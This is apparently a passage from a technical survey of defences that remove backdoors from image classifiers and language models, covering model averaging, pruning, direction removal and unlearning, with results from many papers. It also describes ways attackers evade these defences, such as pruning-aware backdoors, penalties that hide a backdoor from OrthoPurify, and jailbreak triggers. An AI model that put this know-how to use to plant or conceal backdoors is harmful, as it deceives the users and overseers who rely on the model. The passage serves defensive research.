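All the models have learned the same task, so their task changes largely agree and the average preserves them. If each model has a different backdoor, each b_k appears only once in the sum, so averaging divides it by n.

Suppose a weight is 0.20 in the base model. The attacker's training raised it to 1.10 in one model, and it stayed at 0.20 in two others. The average is (1.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/3 = 0.50, so the attacker's change shrinks from 0.90 to 0.30, a third of its size. The other two models may have their own backdoors in other weights, and averaging shrinks those changes to a third as well.

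This can be enough to disable a backdoor completely. In the toy model, suppose the classifier chooses the target class when the score s is above zero, and the ordinary features of some image contribute −5. With v = 10, the trigger raises the score to 5 and the attack succeeds. Averaging three models reduces v to 3.3 and the score to −1.7, so the attack fails. With two models, v is 5 and the score is exactly zero. An attacker who expects averaging could aim for a larger change. If v starts at 30, it is still 10 after averaging three models.

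Averaging does not remove a backdoor that all the models share. If a weight is 1.10 in every model, the average is also 1.10, however many models are included. The shared backdoor survives for the same reason that the models' shared task does. Models share a backdoor when they all descend from one tampered base model, and they can share one when their developers trained on the same poisoned data.

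### How much averaging removes

Averaging is simple enough that the Anti-BAD Challenge, a competition in washing language models, uses it as a baseline. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested it on BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They trained six BERT classifiers to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, five with different backdoors and one with none. The table gives the ASR for each attack before and after averaging.

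| Trigger | Suspect model | Averaged with the clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | All six averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of the target label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

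Averaging five backdoored models removed the backdoors better than averaging one backdoored model with one clean model, as expected, since it leaves a fifth of each backdoor rather than half. Even the clean model put 41.4% of the inputs in the last row in the target class, probably because the trigger words themselves express a sentiment, so the high rates in that row overstate the backdoor's remaining effect. Across four datasets, averaging all six models left an ASR of about 26%, against 20% for a clean model, and reduced clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

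The partners can be trained on different data from the backdoored model, but the defender then needs more of them. Arora and colleagues combined the rare-word model with clean classifiers trained on other collections of reviews. Adding one partner left the ASR between 78.0% and 99.5%, depending on the collection, while adding three reduced it to 13.1%. They also downloaded eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, a public repository, without knowing how they were trained. Adding two of these to a backdoored model reduced its ASR substantially.

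How long each model has trained also matters. When Arora and colleagues averaged a model trained on poisoned data for nine epochs with a clean one trained for three, ASR was still 67.3%. Longer training probably moves the weights further, so that even half of the change is enough for the backdoor to work. An attacker could exploit this by training for longer. Averaging in more models made the results much less sensitive to training length.

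If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public base model, the defender can mix it with the base instead. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) assume that the official base weights are clean. The defender keeps a randomly chosen share ρ of the suspect model's weights, resets the rest to their base values, and then fine-tunes the mixture on as few as 64 clean examples. On average, mixing preserves a share ρ of each weight's change from the base, so it resembles a weighted average. Zhang and colleagues raised ρ from zero until the fine-tuned mixture reached acceptable clean accuracy. In one of their tests, the best value was about 0.2.

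The defender treats word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, separately. A rare trigger word is unlikely to appear in 64 examples, so fine-tuning would not correct its embedding. The defender measures how far each word's embedding has moved from its base value, divides this distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency in ordinary text, and resets the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words. In one poisoned model, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1.

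On three sentiment datasets, *Fine-mixing* reduced the average ASR from 100% to between 12% and 18% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Plain fine-tuning on the same examples left the ASR at essentially 100%. Keeping part of the suspect model was clearly worthwhile on film reviews, where the washed models averaged 89.5% accuracy, while a clean BERT fine-tuned on the same 64 examples reached only 76.1%.

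Washing was less clearly worthwhile on tasks that compare two sentences. One backdoor in a model that recognises duplicate questions kept an ASR of 88.7% after washing with 64 clean examples and 37.8% with 512. With 512 examples, the washed model had a clean accuracy of 80.3%, compared with 77.2% for a clean BERT fine-tuned on the same examples. The defender would gain about three points of accuracy by accepting a backdoor that still works more than a third of the time.

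*Lethe*, presented by Chen and colleagues at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, applies the idea to larger language models. It assumes that a user gives a base model and training data to an outside firm, which returns a fine-tuned model. The user lacks the resources to repeat the full fine-tuning but can train a LoRA adapter on the original base with 10% of the data. Adding the adapter to the base gives a clean model, which the user merges with the suspect one.

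For the merge, they use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. If φ is the angle between them and t is the position along the arc, the merged weights are

[sin((1 − t)φ)/sin φ] θ_suspect + [sin(tφ)/sin φ] θ_clean.

Halfway between two models, spherical interpolation multiplies each model's weights by 1/(2cos(φ/2)), where φ is the angle between the two weight vectors. For an angle of 10 degrees this is 0.502, so the result is almost the same as a plain average. In a test on Llama-2, the two methods got the same overall score for clean accuracy and backdoor removal.

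*Lethe* also changes the prompt. It picks out keywords from each input and appends their dictionary definitions to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In one attack on Llama-2, the backdoor activated only when the words "instantly" and "frankly" both appeared. The ASR was 100% after plain fine-tuning, 98.2% with the definitions alone, 12.9% with the merge alone, and 3.1% with both. The full improvement therefore requires altering every prompt as well as using the merged weights.

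On GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the full method left an ASR below 7% for all five attacks on two classification tasks. Three of those attacks edit the weights directly. The method worked less well against a chat backdoor with a trigger spread over several turns, which still had an ASR of 16% in DeepSeek-R1. Clean accuracy usually changed little, but it fell from 93% to 79% in one test on DeepSeek-R1.

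Chen and colleagues also tried the method on two models without a backdoor, and accuracy changed by less than one point. In another test, the attacker expected the merge and subtracted a clean model's changes from the backdoored weights in advance. *Lethe* still reduced the attack success rate to between 9% and 15% across five models.

### When there is no second model

The main objection to averaging is that the defender often lacks suitable models to average with. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs other models with the same architecture and task, and Chen and colleagues object that these may be hard to find.

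The base model may serve as the clean model. *Fine-mixing* and *Lethe* both rely on it, and in Chen and colleagues' scenario the user has it because they supplied it. This works against a dishonest contractor or a tampered fine-tuned version on a public repository, but not if the backdoor dates from pretraining, like those of Souly and colleagues. The base model then has the same backdoor, so mixing it with the fine-tuned model leaves the backdoor in place.

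Arora and colleagues argue that the models averaged with a suspect model need not be trustworthy, provided that their backdoors are different. Popular base models have many fine-tuned versions, so suitable models may be easy to find for common tasks. But averaging works best between models from the same base, which are also the most likely to share a backdoor. Downloading more of them would not help remove a backdoor planted before they diverged.

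The defender can also make a second model from the suspect one, as in NAD, but averaging the two works poorly. If clean fine-tuning reduces v from 10 to 9.5, the average of the two models still has v = 9.75.

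## Cutting out the neurons or weight directions that carry a backdoor

In the toy model, a defender who knew which weight was v could set it to zero, and would not need a second model or any training. Pruning methods try to do the same in real networks. They assume that a backdoor sits in a small part of the network and that this part looks unusual even when no trigger is present. They differ mainly in what they count as unusual.

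### Channels that stay silent on clean images

Gu and colleagues noticed that triggered images activated neurons that were inactive on clean ones. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) bases a defence on this observation. The defender runs the clean set through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. They then remove channels one at a time, starting with the least active, and stop when clean accuracy has fallen too far.

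In their tests, pruning went through three phases. The first channels removed did not respond to any input, so losing them had no effect. The next ones responded only to the trigger, so the attack success rate (ASR) collapsed while clean accuracy held. After that, pruning began to remove channels that the clean task needs. The defender sees only clean accuracy, so they cannot tell that the second phase has ended until the third begins. The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels were gone. When the defender accepted an accuracy loss of about 4%, ASR fell from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% for a spoken-digit recogniser, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector.

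Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat pruning. The attacker prunes the dormant channels first, trains the backdoor into the remaining channels, and then restores the pruned ones with lower biases so that they stay inactive. A defender who prunes the least active channels removes the restored ones and leaves the backdoor intact. On the face recogniser, pruning had reduced clean accuracy to below 23% before the attack success rate began to fall.

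But a backdoor that shares channels with the clean task receives gradients from clean images, so fine-tuning can change it. Fine-pruning therefore prunes first, then fine-tunes. On the spoken digits, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 43.5% for the ordinary attack and 52% for the pruning-aware one, while fine-pruning left 2% and 0%. On the traffic-sign detector, the rates after fine-pruning were still 29% and 37%, partly because any wrong answer counted as a successful attack.

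Fine-pruning did less well in later tests. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* found that after fine-pruning with 500 clean images, a blended-trigger attack still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 65%. Low activity on clean images apparently does not reliably distinguish the backdoor's channels from the rest.

### Neurons that are easy to provoke

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that a small change in their weights can activate. When its developers perturbed the neurons of backdoored classifiers to raise the loss on clean images, the classifiers made more mistakes than a clean one did. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, even though the images contained no trigger.

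Suppose a backdoor neuron outputs max(0, w·h + b), where h is the input from the previous layer. This output corresponds to t in the toy model. On a clean image, w·h is 2 and b is −2.2, so the neuron outputs zero. Raising w by 40% and shrinking b by 40% changes the output to 2.8 − 1.32 = 1.48. With v = 10, that adds 14.8 to the target class's score.

ANP gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solves

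min over m of { α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) },

where every entry of δ and ξ lies between −ε and ε. L is the average loss on the clean set, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's own number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second makes it stay accurate under the worst perturbation of size ε. In the example, a mask of zero leaves the perturbed neuron with 0.4 × 2 − 1.32 = −0.52, so it outputs zero again. Masking the neuron therefore lowers the second term and costs nothing in the first.

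For each batch, the defender starts δ and ξ at random values, moves them one step in the direction that raises the loss, clips them to the allowed range and then updates m. After 2,000 batches, the defender prunes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The ResNet-18 network tested has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so the method fits far fewer values than fine-tuning and can work with less data.

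With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2, ANP brought ASR below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. For the blended trigger, pruning 233 neurons was enough. A more thorough search for the worst perturbation, with ten steps instead of one, raised ASR for the blended trigger to 31%, because at that size of perturbation many ordinary neurons become sensitive too.

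ANP also has trouble with very small clean sets and small networks. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that with only ten clean images the perturbed network no longer favours the target class, so the perturbation stops pointing to the backdoor. In a small network, removing a whole channel also takes away much that the clean task needs. Their method masks individual weights instead and perturbs the image rather than the network:

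min over m of the average of α ℓ(f(x; m ⊙ θ), y) + β max over Δ of ℓ(f(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ), y) + γ‖m‖₁, with ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ.

Here θ is the full set of weights, and Δ is a single pattern that is added to every image to stand in for the unknown trigger. The last term pushes mask values towards zero. A mask value can stay at a fraction such as 0.3, so the defender doesn't have to choose a cut-off.

On a small VGG network with a patch backdoor and 50 clean images, clean accuracy fell from 86% to 73% with weight masking and to 50% with ANP. For one Trojan trigger on ResNet-18 with 200 images, weight masking left an ASR of 11% and ANP left 66%. Chai and Chen include images that already belong to the target class in the ASR, so a clean model would score about 10%. On the small network with 50 images, weight masking still left an ASR of 45% for one nearly invisible trigger.

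### Finding sensitive channels without any data

A defender with no clean images can still inspect the weights. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reason that a small trigger can change the prediction only if some channel reacts strongly to a small change in the image. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the image that caused it. It is hard to compute exactly, but for channel k in layer l it is at most

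‖w_k‖ · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) · … · σ(W⁽¹⁾),

where w_k holds the channel's own weights and σ(W) is the most that a layer can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share every factor except the first, so the defender only has to compare the norms of the channels' own weights. Channel Lipschitz Pruning removes each channel whose norm exceeds μ + u·s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation for the layer.

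Suppose a layer has 16 channels, of which 15 have norm 1.0 and one has norm 2.6. The mean is 17.6/16 = 1.1. The variance is (15 × 0.1² + 1.5²)/16 = 0.15, so the standard deviation s is 0.387. With u = 3, the cut-off is 1.1 + 3 × 0.387 = 2.26, and the method removes the channel with norm 2.6.

If two channels have norm 2.6, the mean rises to 1.2 and s to 0.529. The cut-off is then 2.79, so both channels are kept. In general, at u = 3, equally large outliers stay within the cut-off if they make up a tenth or more of the layer, so no channel can exceed it in a layer with ten channels or fewer. Image classifiers usually have much wider layers, but an attacker could exploit the rule by spreading a backdoor over many channels, or by editing the weights by hand to keep every norm ordinary.

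Against seven attacks not designed to evade it, the method reduced average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.5% to 1.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by about one point or less, and a run took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. Backdoors whose triggers differ from image to image were the hardest to remove and still had an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10.

The defender still has to choose the cut-off u. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet, and found that values between 3 and 4 suited most architectures. For one VGG-16 network the best value was about 9, which did not work elsewhere. A defender without clean data cannot check whether the chosen cut-off has damaged the model.

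### Unlearning the clean task to expose the backdoor

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) first train the suspect model to maximise its loss on about 500 clean images, until it classifies them no better than guessing. The backdoor survives because training on clean images barely changes it, which is also why fine-tuning so often fails to remove it. The damaged model then tends to put every clean image in the backdoor's target class, so the defender can identify the target.

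In the second step, the defender freezes the damaged weights and learns one mask value between 0 and 1 for each filter (the group of weights that produces a channel), this time to minimise the loss on the same images. The masks apply to whole filters because, if the defender could adjust every neuron, recovery would simply reverse the damage and reveal nothing. The defender treats filters whose mask values fall close to zero as suspect and prunes them from the original, undamaged model. The defender can raise the cut-off to prune more filters until the drop in clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

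Li and colleagues attribute the low mask values to recovery reusing backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features. A simpler explanation is that the damaged model assigns clean images to the target class, so turning down the filters responsible quickly reduces the loss. Either way, like Neural Attention Distillation, the method works only if the backdoor's filters respond at least weakly to clean images.

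For one patch backdoor, removing 41 neurons reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.2% with little loss of accuracy. The method did better than Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) on nine of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and on all five that Li and colleagues tried on a subset of ImageNet. ANP did worst against attacks that control the training procedure or edit the weights directly, which suggests those backdoors are more entangled with ordinary features.

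### Where a backdoor sits in a language model

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and an MLP instead of convolutional channels. The attention heads move information between tokens, and the MLP is a small network that processes each token's representation separately. Researchers have tried to identify which of these components carry a backdoor, mostly in cases where they already knew the trigger.

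In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) present evidence that MLPs in the early layers carry the backdoor. They studied GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and three-layer toy models (338,000 parameters), with backdoors that made the models switch to toxic or negative words. In one test, they replaced a module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. In a toy model, 35% of the most likely next words after the trigger were negative, and replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs reduced this to zero. Replacing the second attention layer's output did not weaken the backdoor, but replacing the third's reduced the figure to 8%, so attention contributed too.

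They also replaced whole modules with a simple matrix,

A = Σ σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ,

where the aᵢ are the main directions in which the module's outputs vary and the researcher sets the σᵢ by hand. Changing the σᵢ strengthens or weakens the backdoor. To find the right directions, a defender needs data that contains the trigger, although not the knowledge of what the trigger is.

Other work suggests that some attention heads carry the backdoor. In *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), Yu and colleagues score each head by the average change in the backdoor's output when that head is disabled. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports that disabling about 3% of the heads can be enough to suppress the behaviour. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), Yu and colleagues also combine the critical heads into a "backdoor vector", which they add to the model's activations to strengthen the backdoor or subtract to suppress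 it. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), making a single head in a critical layer attend evenly to all earlier tokens lowered ASR by 38% to 60%.

These heads stand out when the trigger is present. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers give certain heads highly consistent attention patterns. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the top 1% of heads attended much more to trigger tokens than to other tokens, but only on poisoned inputs, so a defender who runs the model on clean text would not see the effect.

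The largest models in this group of studies are the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, so that three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French or German. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, located these backdoors by activation patching. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes the technique as three runs of the model. The first run includes the trigger. The second replaces the trigger with noise, and the output returns to English. The third repeats the second but restores one component's activation from the first. The further the output moves back towards French, the more that component matters.

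Lasnier and colleagues used fake Latin triggers instead of noise and ranked the heads by this measure. They then ranked the heads again by how much they matter when there is no trigger and the preceding text is in French or German. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, where chance would give almost none. The backdoor works largely through heads that the model already uses to choose its output language. Disabling the shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model made it worse at continuing in German both with the trigger and after ordinary German text, so cutting them out would also remove some of the model's ability to write German.

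The studies differ on which components matter. Another study, cited in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found the clearest traces in the deeper layers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different stages of the same process. In the Gaperon models, information about the trigger forms in the first quarter of the layers, which is consistent with Lamparth and Reuel's finding that early MLPs matter. The most important shared attention heads in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, however, are in layers 27 and 30.

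Model size and task probably explain some of the remaining difference. A three-layer model has few components that could hold a backdoor, while a large multilingual model already has attention heads for choosing a language, which a language-switching backdoor can use. Producing toxic text after a random phrase may require a new association, which MLPs could supply. The Gaperon backdoors were also planted during pretraining, while Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned theirs into models that were already trained. No study has varied these factors one at a time. If MLP layers also hold redundant copies of a backdoor, as Li and Kim report, removing one may leave another working.

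### Removing directions instead of neurons

A backdoor that shares heads and neurons with ordinary behaviour may still use its own directions within them. A direction is a particular combination of inputs to a layer, and a defender can remove one without deleting any neuron. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called OrthoPurify that does this for models that answer questions about images. In these models, an adapter connects an image encoder to a language model, and in the main experiments the attacker fine-tunes only the adapter. The defender has the suspect adapter, the public pretrained adapter it started from, and a few clean samples.

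For each weight matrix, the defender computes the update ΔW = W_suspect − W_pretrained. A singular value decomposition splits this update into directions, ordered by how much each contributes to it, and the defender keeps the top ten as the columns of a matrix V_s. The defender could identify the directions the attacker added by comparing V_s with the directions of a clean update, but doesn't have one.

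OrthoPurify makes a rough one. The defender fine-tunes the pretrained adapter for eight steps on 64 clean samples and takes the top ten directions of that update as V_c. Eight steps are far too few to produce a finished adapter, but they show where clean training is heading. Treating each step's gradient as a noisy sample of an average gradient, Yang and colleagues bound the error in these directions by

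sin Θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ₁₀ − σ₁₁),

where ‖E‖ is the noise, which shrinks as 1/√T over T steps, and the σ are singular values of the average gradient. If there is a clear gap between the tenth and the eleventh, a few steps suffice. In their tests, two steps already gave almost the same suspicious directions as a fully trained clean adapter.

The defender then computes the principal angles between the two sets of directions, whose cosines are the singular values of V_sᵀV_c. Most angles were below 30 degrees. At least one was above 70 degrees in all six attacks, so the suspect update contained a direction that clean training hardly used. Yang and colleagues say that the attack has "hijacked" such directions. The defender collects every direction with an angle above 50 degrees in a matrix D and subtracts its share of the update:

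W_washed = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ.

For example, suppose the suspect update uses input directions 1 and 3, and the clean one uses 1 and 2. Direction 1 is in both updates, so its angle is 0 degrees and it is kept. Direction 3 is at 90 degrees to everything in the clean update, so it goes into D. Removing it changes a row of ΔW from (0.6, 0, 0.2) to (0.6, 0, 0).

The main tests covered LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, each on image captioning and visual question answering. The attacks made the models output "you have been hacked lol" when an image contained the trigger. Washing reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from between 82% and 100% to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Each test used 512 images, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The table shows utility on clean images before and after washing, measured by CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones,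 and by accuracy for question answering.

| Attack | LLaVA, captions | Qwen3-VL, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 121.5 → 125.9 | 70.9 → 71.6 | 76.9 → 77.5 | 84.2 → 80.0 |
| Blended | 130.0 → 131.8 | 67.9 → 70.0 | 67.8 → 65.5 | 83.6 → 86.0 |
| WaNet | 121.5 → 126.2 | 68.0 → 69.8 | 76.1 → 79.7 | 84.9 → 84.6 |
| ISSBA (invisible, varies by image) | 126.7 → 125.1 | 66.0 → 64.9 | 66.4 → 66.8 | 83.1 → 84.8 |
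| TrojVLM (phrase inside a normal answer) | 107.7 → 130.1 | 79.2 → 74.1 | 75.4 → 76.7 | 83.7 → 81.3 |
| VLOOD (phrase inside a normal answer) | 117.4 → 121.8 | 25.0 → 25.0 | 70.2 → 61.4 | 85.3 → 84.6 |

Utility usually changed little, but it fell by almost nine points in one case. Washing a LLaVA model that had no backdoor lowered its question-answering score from 71.0 to 66.9, although three other clean models improved slightly. The clean samples don't have to match the task exactly. Samples from another photo collection still gave an attack success rate of 0%, but LLaVA's captioning score fell from 121.5 to 111.8.

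The choice of directions matters more than their number. For the patch attack on LLaVA, OrthoPurify removed three directions per matrix, which accounted for 3.4% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries). Removing three random directions left an average ASR of 71%, and removing the three that most closely matched clean training left 84%. When Yang and colleagues kept only the hijacked directions and discarded the rest of the update, the backdoor mostly stopped working, so it evidently relies on ordinary task directions too, much as the Gaperon backdoors rely on ordinary language heads.

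Older methods did far worse in the same tests. On Qwen3-VL, ANP and Channel Lipschitz Pruning left ASR above 93% for every attack. ANP may have failed partly because Yang and colleagues allowed perturbations of only 0.012, compared with 0.4 in the original work on image classifiers. Fine-pruning reduced ASR to 0.6% for the patch attack on LLaVA but left at least 93% of the energy in the hijacked directions. Training the fine-pruned model on as few as 50 poisoned samples brought back a high ASR, while ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify.

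OrthoPurify also reduced ASR to between 0% and 1.6% in LLaVA-13B, Qwen3-VL-4B, a LoRA adapter, and in LLaVA-7B models where the attacker had fine-tuned the image encoder or the whole network. A different attack, which planted a backdoor only in the image encoder, still had an ASR of 6.8% afterward, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% on clean images. Like *Fine-mixing* and *Lethe*, OrthoPurify cannot remove a backdoor from pretraining, because it would not appear in ΔW.

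An attacker who knows the method can make the angles smaller by training the backdoor with a penalty on any part of the update outside the clean directions. With a moderate penalty, ASR was still 91% to 96% after washing at the default threshold of 50 degrees. It fell to at most 25% at a threshold of 30 degrees and to zero at 20 degrees. With a stronger penalty, the backdoor stopped working even without washing. Lowering the threshold also removes some directions that clean training uses, and LLaVA's caption scores changed by between −8.5 and +5.4 points. A defender cannot tell from the model whether the attacker prepared for OrthoPurify, so it is safer to start at 20 degrees and raise the threshold only if utility suffers.

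## Finding the trigger or the poisoned data and training it away

Most of the methods described so far don't use examples that contain the trigger. A defender who has some can train the model to give the correct output when the trigger is present, as in the robot test in *TMT*. These examples might come from the poisoned training data, a user who reports a failure, or a search for inputs that activate the backdoor.

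### When part of the poisoned data is known

A developer who still has the training set may discover after training that an attacker poisoned some of it. The exact remedy is to delete the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch. Retraining takes as much compute as the original training, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning methods, which adjust the existing weights to resemble those of a retrained model. They designed most of these methods for privacy requests, where the developer knows which examples to delete.

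A developer will probably find only some of the poisoned data. To test this case, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, added a small white patch to 500 CIFAR-10 training images (1% of the set), labelled them all as class zero, and revealed between 10% and 100% of them to the unlearning method. Retraining without the revealed images removed the backdoor when all 500 were revealed. It made no difference when fewer than 80% were revealed, and even 80% was not enough, because the 100 poisoned images left in a training set of almost 50,000 planted the backdoor again. Fine-tuning on the remaining data fails for the same reason.

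One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), worked with only 50 of the 500 images. It never trains on the remaining data. For each weight, it measures how sensitive the loss on the known poison is to that weight, then divides that by the same sensitivity for the loss on the rest of the training set. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, SSD shrinks the weight in proportion to the ratio. In the toy model, v would have a very high ratio because it affects only triggered images. In the backdoored network, a few weights had ratios of around 800.

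SSD reduced clean accuracy by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a later version that dampens more and more weights until the model stops giving the attacker's label to most of the known poison. In the paper's tests, this version reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

SSD also assumes, as pruning does, that the damage is concentrated in a few weights. Goel and colleagues tested it on a model trained with half of the cat and dog labels swapped, which is a systematic error without a trigger. No weight had a ratio above 200, and SSD did not reduce the confusion between the two classes.

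Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why a few leftover backdoor examples do so much harm. All the poisoned images share a trigger and a label, so a model can learn the rule from a handful and apply it to every other triggered image. By contrast, a randomly mislabelled image teaches the model little beyond its own wrong label.

This method lets the model relearn the backdoor but is designed to control which part of the network learns it. The developer adds spare channels to the network and trains the original channels to unlearn the known poison. The developer then fine-tunes the enlarged network on the whole training set, including any undiscovered poison. All the known poisoned images pass through one fixed subset of the spare channels, while every other image gets its own random subset. The fixed subset learns the backdoor quickly, so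 training pushes the original channels less strongly to learn it. Finally, the developer deletes the spare channels.

The table gives averages for CIFAR-10 over ten discovery rates and three kinds of corruption: a trigger, swapped classes and random mislabelling.

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known bad data | 53.6% | 90.5% |
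| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion scores badly here because it damages the network when the corruption has no common pattern. It does well on triggers, which it was designed for. A defender who doesn't know what kind of corruption to expect is therefore safer with REM, but REM needs the full training set, which few defenders have.

Deleting data can also be dangerous. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who adds a set of examples that together have almost no effect on the model. The attacker then asks the developer to remove some of them, and the rest make the model misclassify a chosen input.

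### When all of it is known

Knowing every poisoned example is not enough for most approximate unlearning methods to remove the poison's effects. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight such methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the original training computation. None matched retraining across all the attacks.

Several of these attacks have no trigger. A targeted attack slightly changes some training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images, an indiscriminate attack reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Ten epochs of continued training on the remaining data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. This usually failed against targeted attacks. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on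 the known poison, weakened targeted attacks on the image classifier, but in the indiscriminate case it reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

*MUBox* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning methods, reports a similar failure with flipped labels. Two methods preserved the model's ordinary performance, but the model still mislabelled almost all of the known bad examples.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also used a harmless form of poisoning to check whether unlearning had worked. They added random noise ξ to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to each original image, and then

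I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖),

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model retains nothing of the noise, these values average zero. They did not, although a standard test, which guesses from the loss whether an example was in the training set, had suggested that most of the methods worked. A developer who relied on the standard test would have declared the data gone too early.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures, which they checked on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing the shift takes more steps. The shift is also roughly at right angles to the gradients of clean examples, so training on clean data hardly reverses it, as with v in the toy model. They conclude that unlearning has to use the poisoned examples.

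Gradient ascent does use them but is still unreliable, probably in part because it pushes the model away from the wrong answer without indicating the right one. Goel and colleagues found that a method that moves away from the old outputs worked well on medical images with only two classes, tumour or no tumour, even when it was given little of the poisoned data. With two classes, rejecting the wrong label leaves only the correct one. With ten classes, or with free text, the defender has to supply the correct output.

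### Repairing a language model from one failure

*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models, starting from a single reported failure, which consists of a prompt x and the model's unsafe response r. It focuses on jailbreak backdoors, where the trigger makes the model comply with any harmful request. The defender has the model's weights and 300 trustworthy examples, half of them with harmful prompts, but none of the training data. The defender also doesn't know whether the reported prompt contains a trigger, since models sometimes give unsafe answers without one.

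The first step is to find the tokens responsible. The defender computes

L = −Σ log P(rⱼ | x, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁),

which is small when the model considers the reported response likely. Each prompt token i then gets a score equal to the length of the gradient of L with respect to that token's embedding. A high score means that a slight change to the token would strongly affect how likely the response is.

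A clustering algorithm splits the scores into a high and a low group, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger's length. For example, if eight tokens score 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 1.9, 2.2, 2.0, 0.4 and 0.3, the fourth to sixth tokens are the suspected trigger. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the high group typically included over 90% of the real trigger tokens, and 81% to 91% of the tokens in that group belonged to the trigger.

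In the second step, the defender inserts the suspected trigger into the 150 harmful prompts, at random positions but in the original order. The defender then fine-tunes the model to refuse these prompts, along with the same prompts without the trigger. The full objective is

L_refuse + KL_harm + KL_safe.

The last two terms penalise changes in the model's output probabilities on untriggered harmful prompts and on harmless ones. They keep the model from learning to refuse everything and limit the damage when the first step mistakes an ordinary word for part of the trigger.

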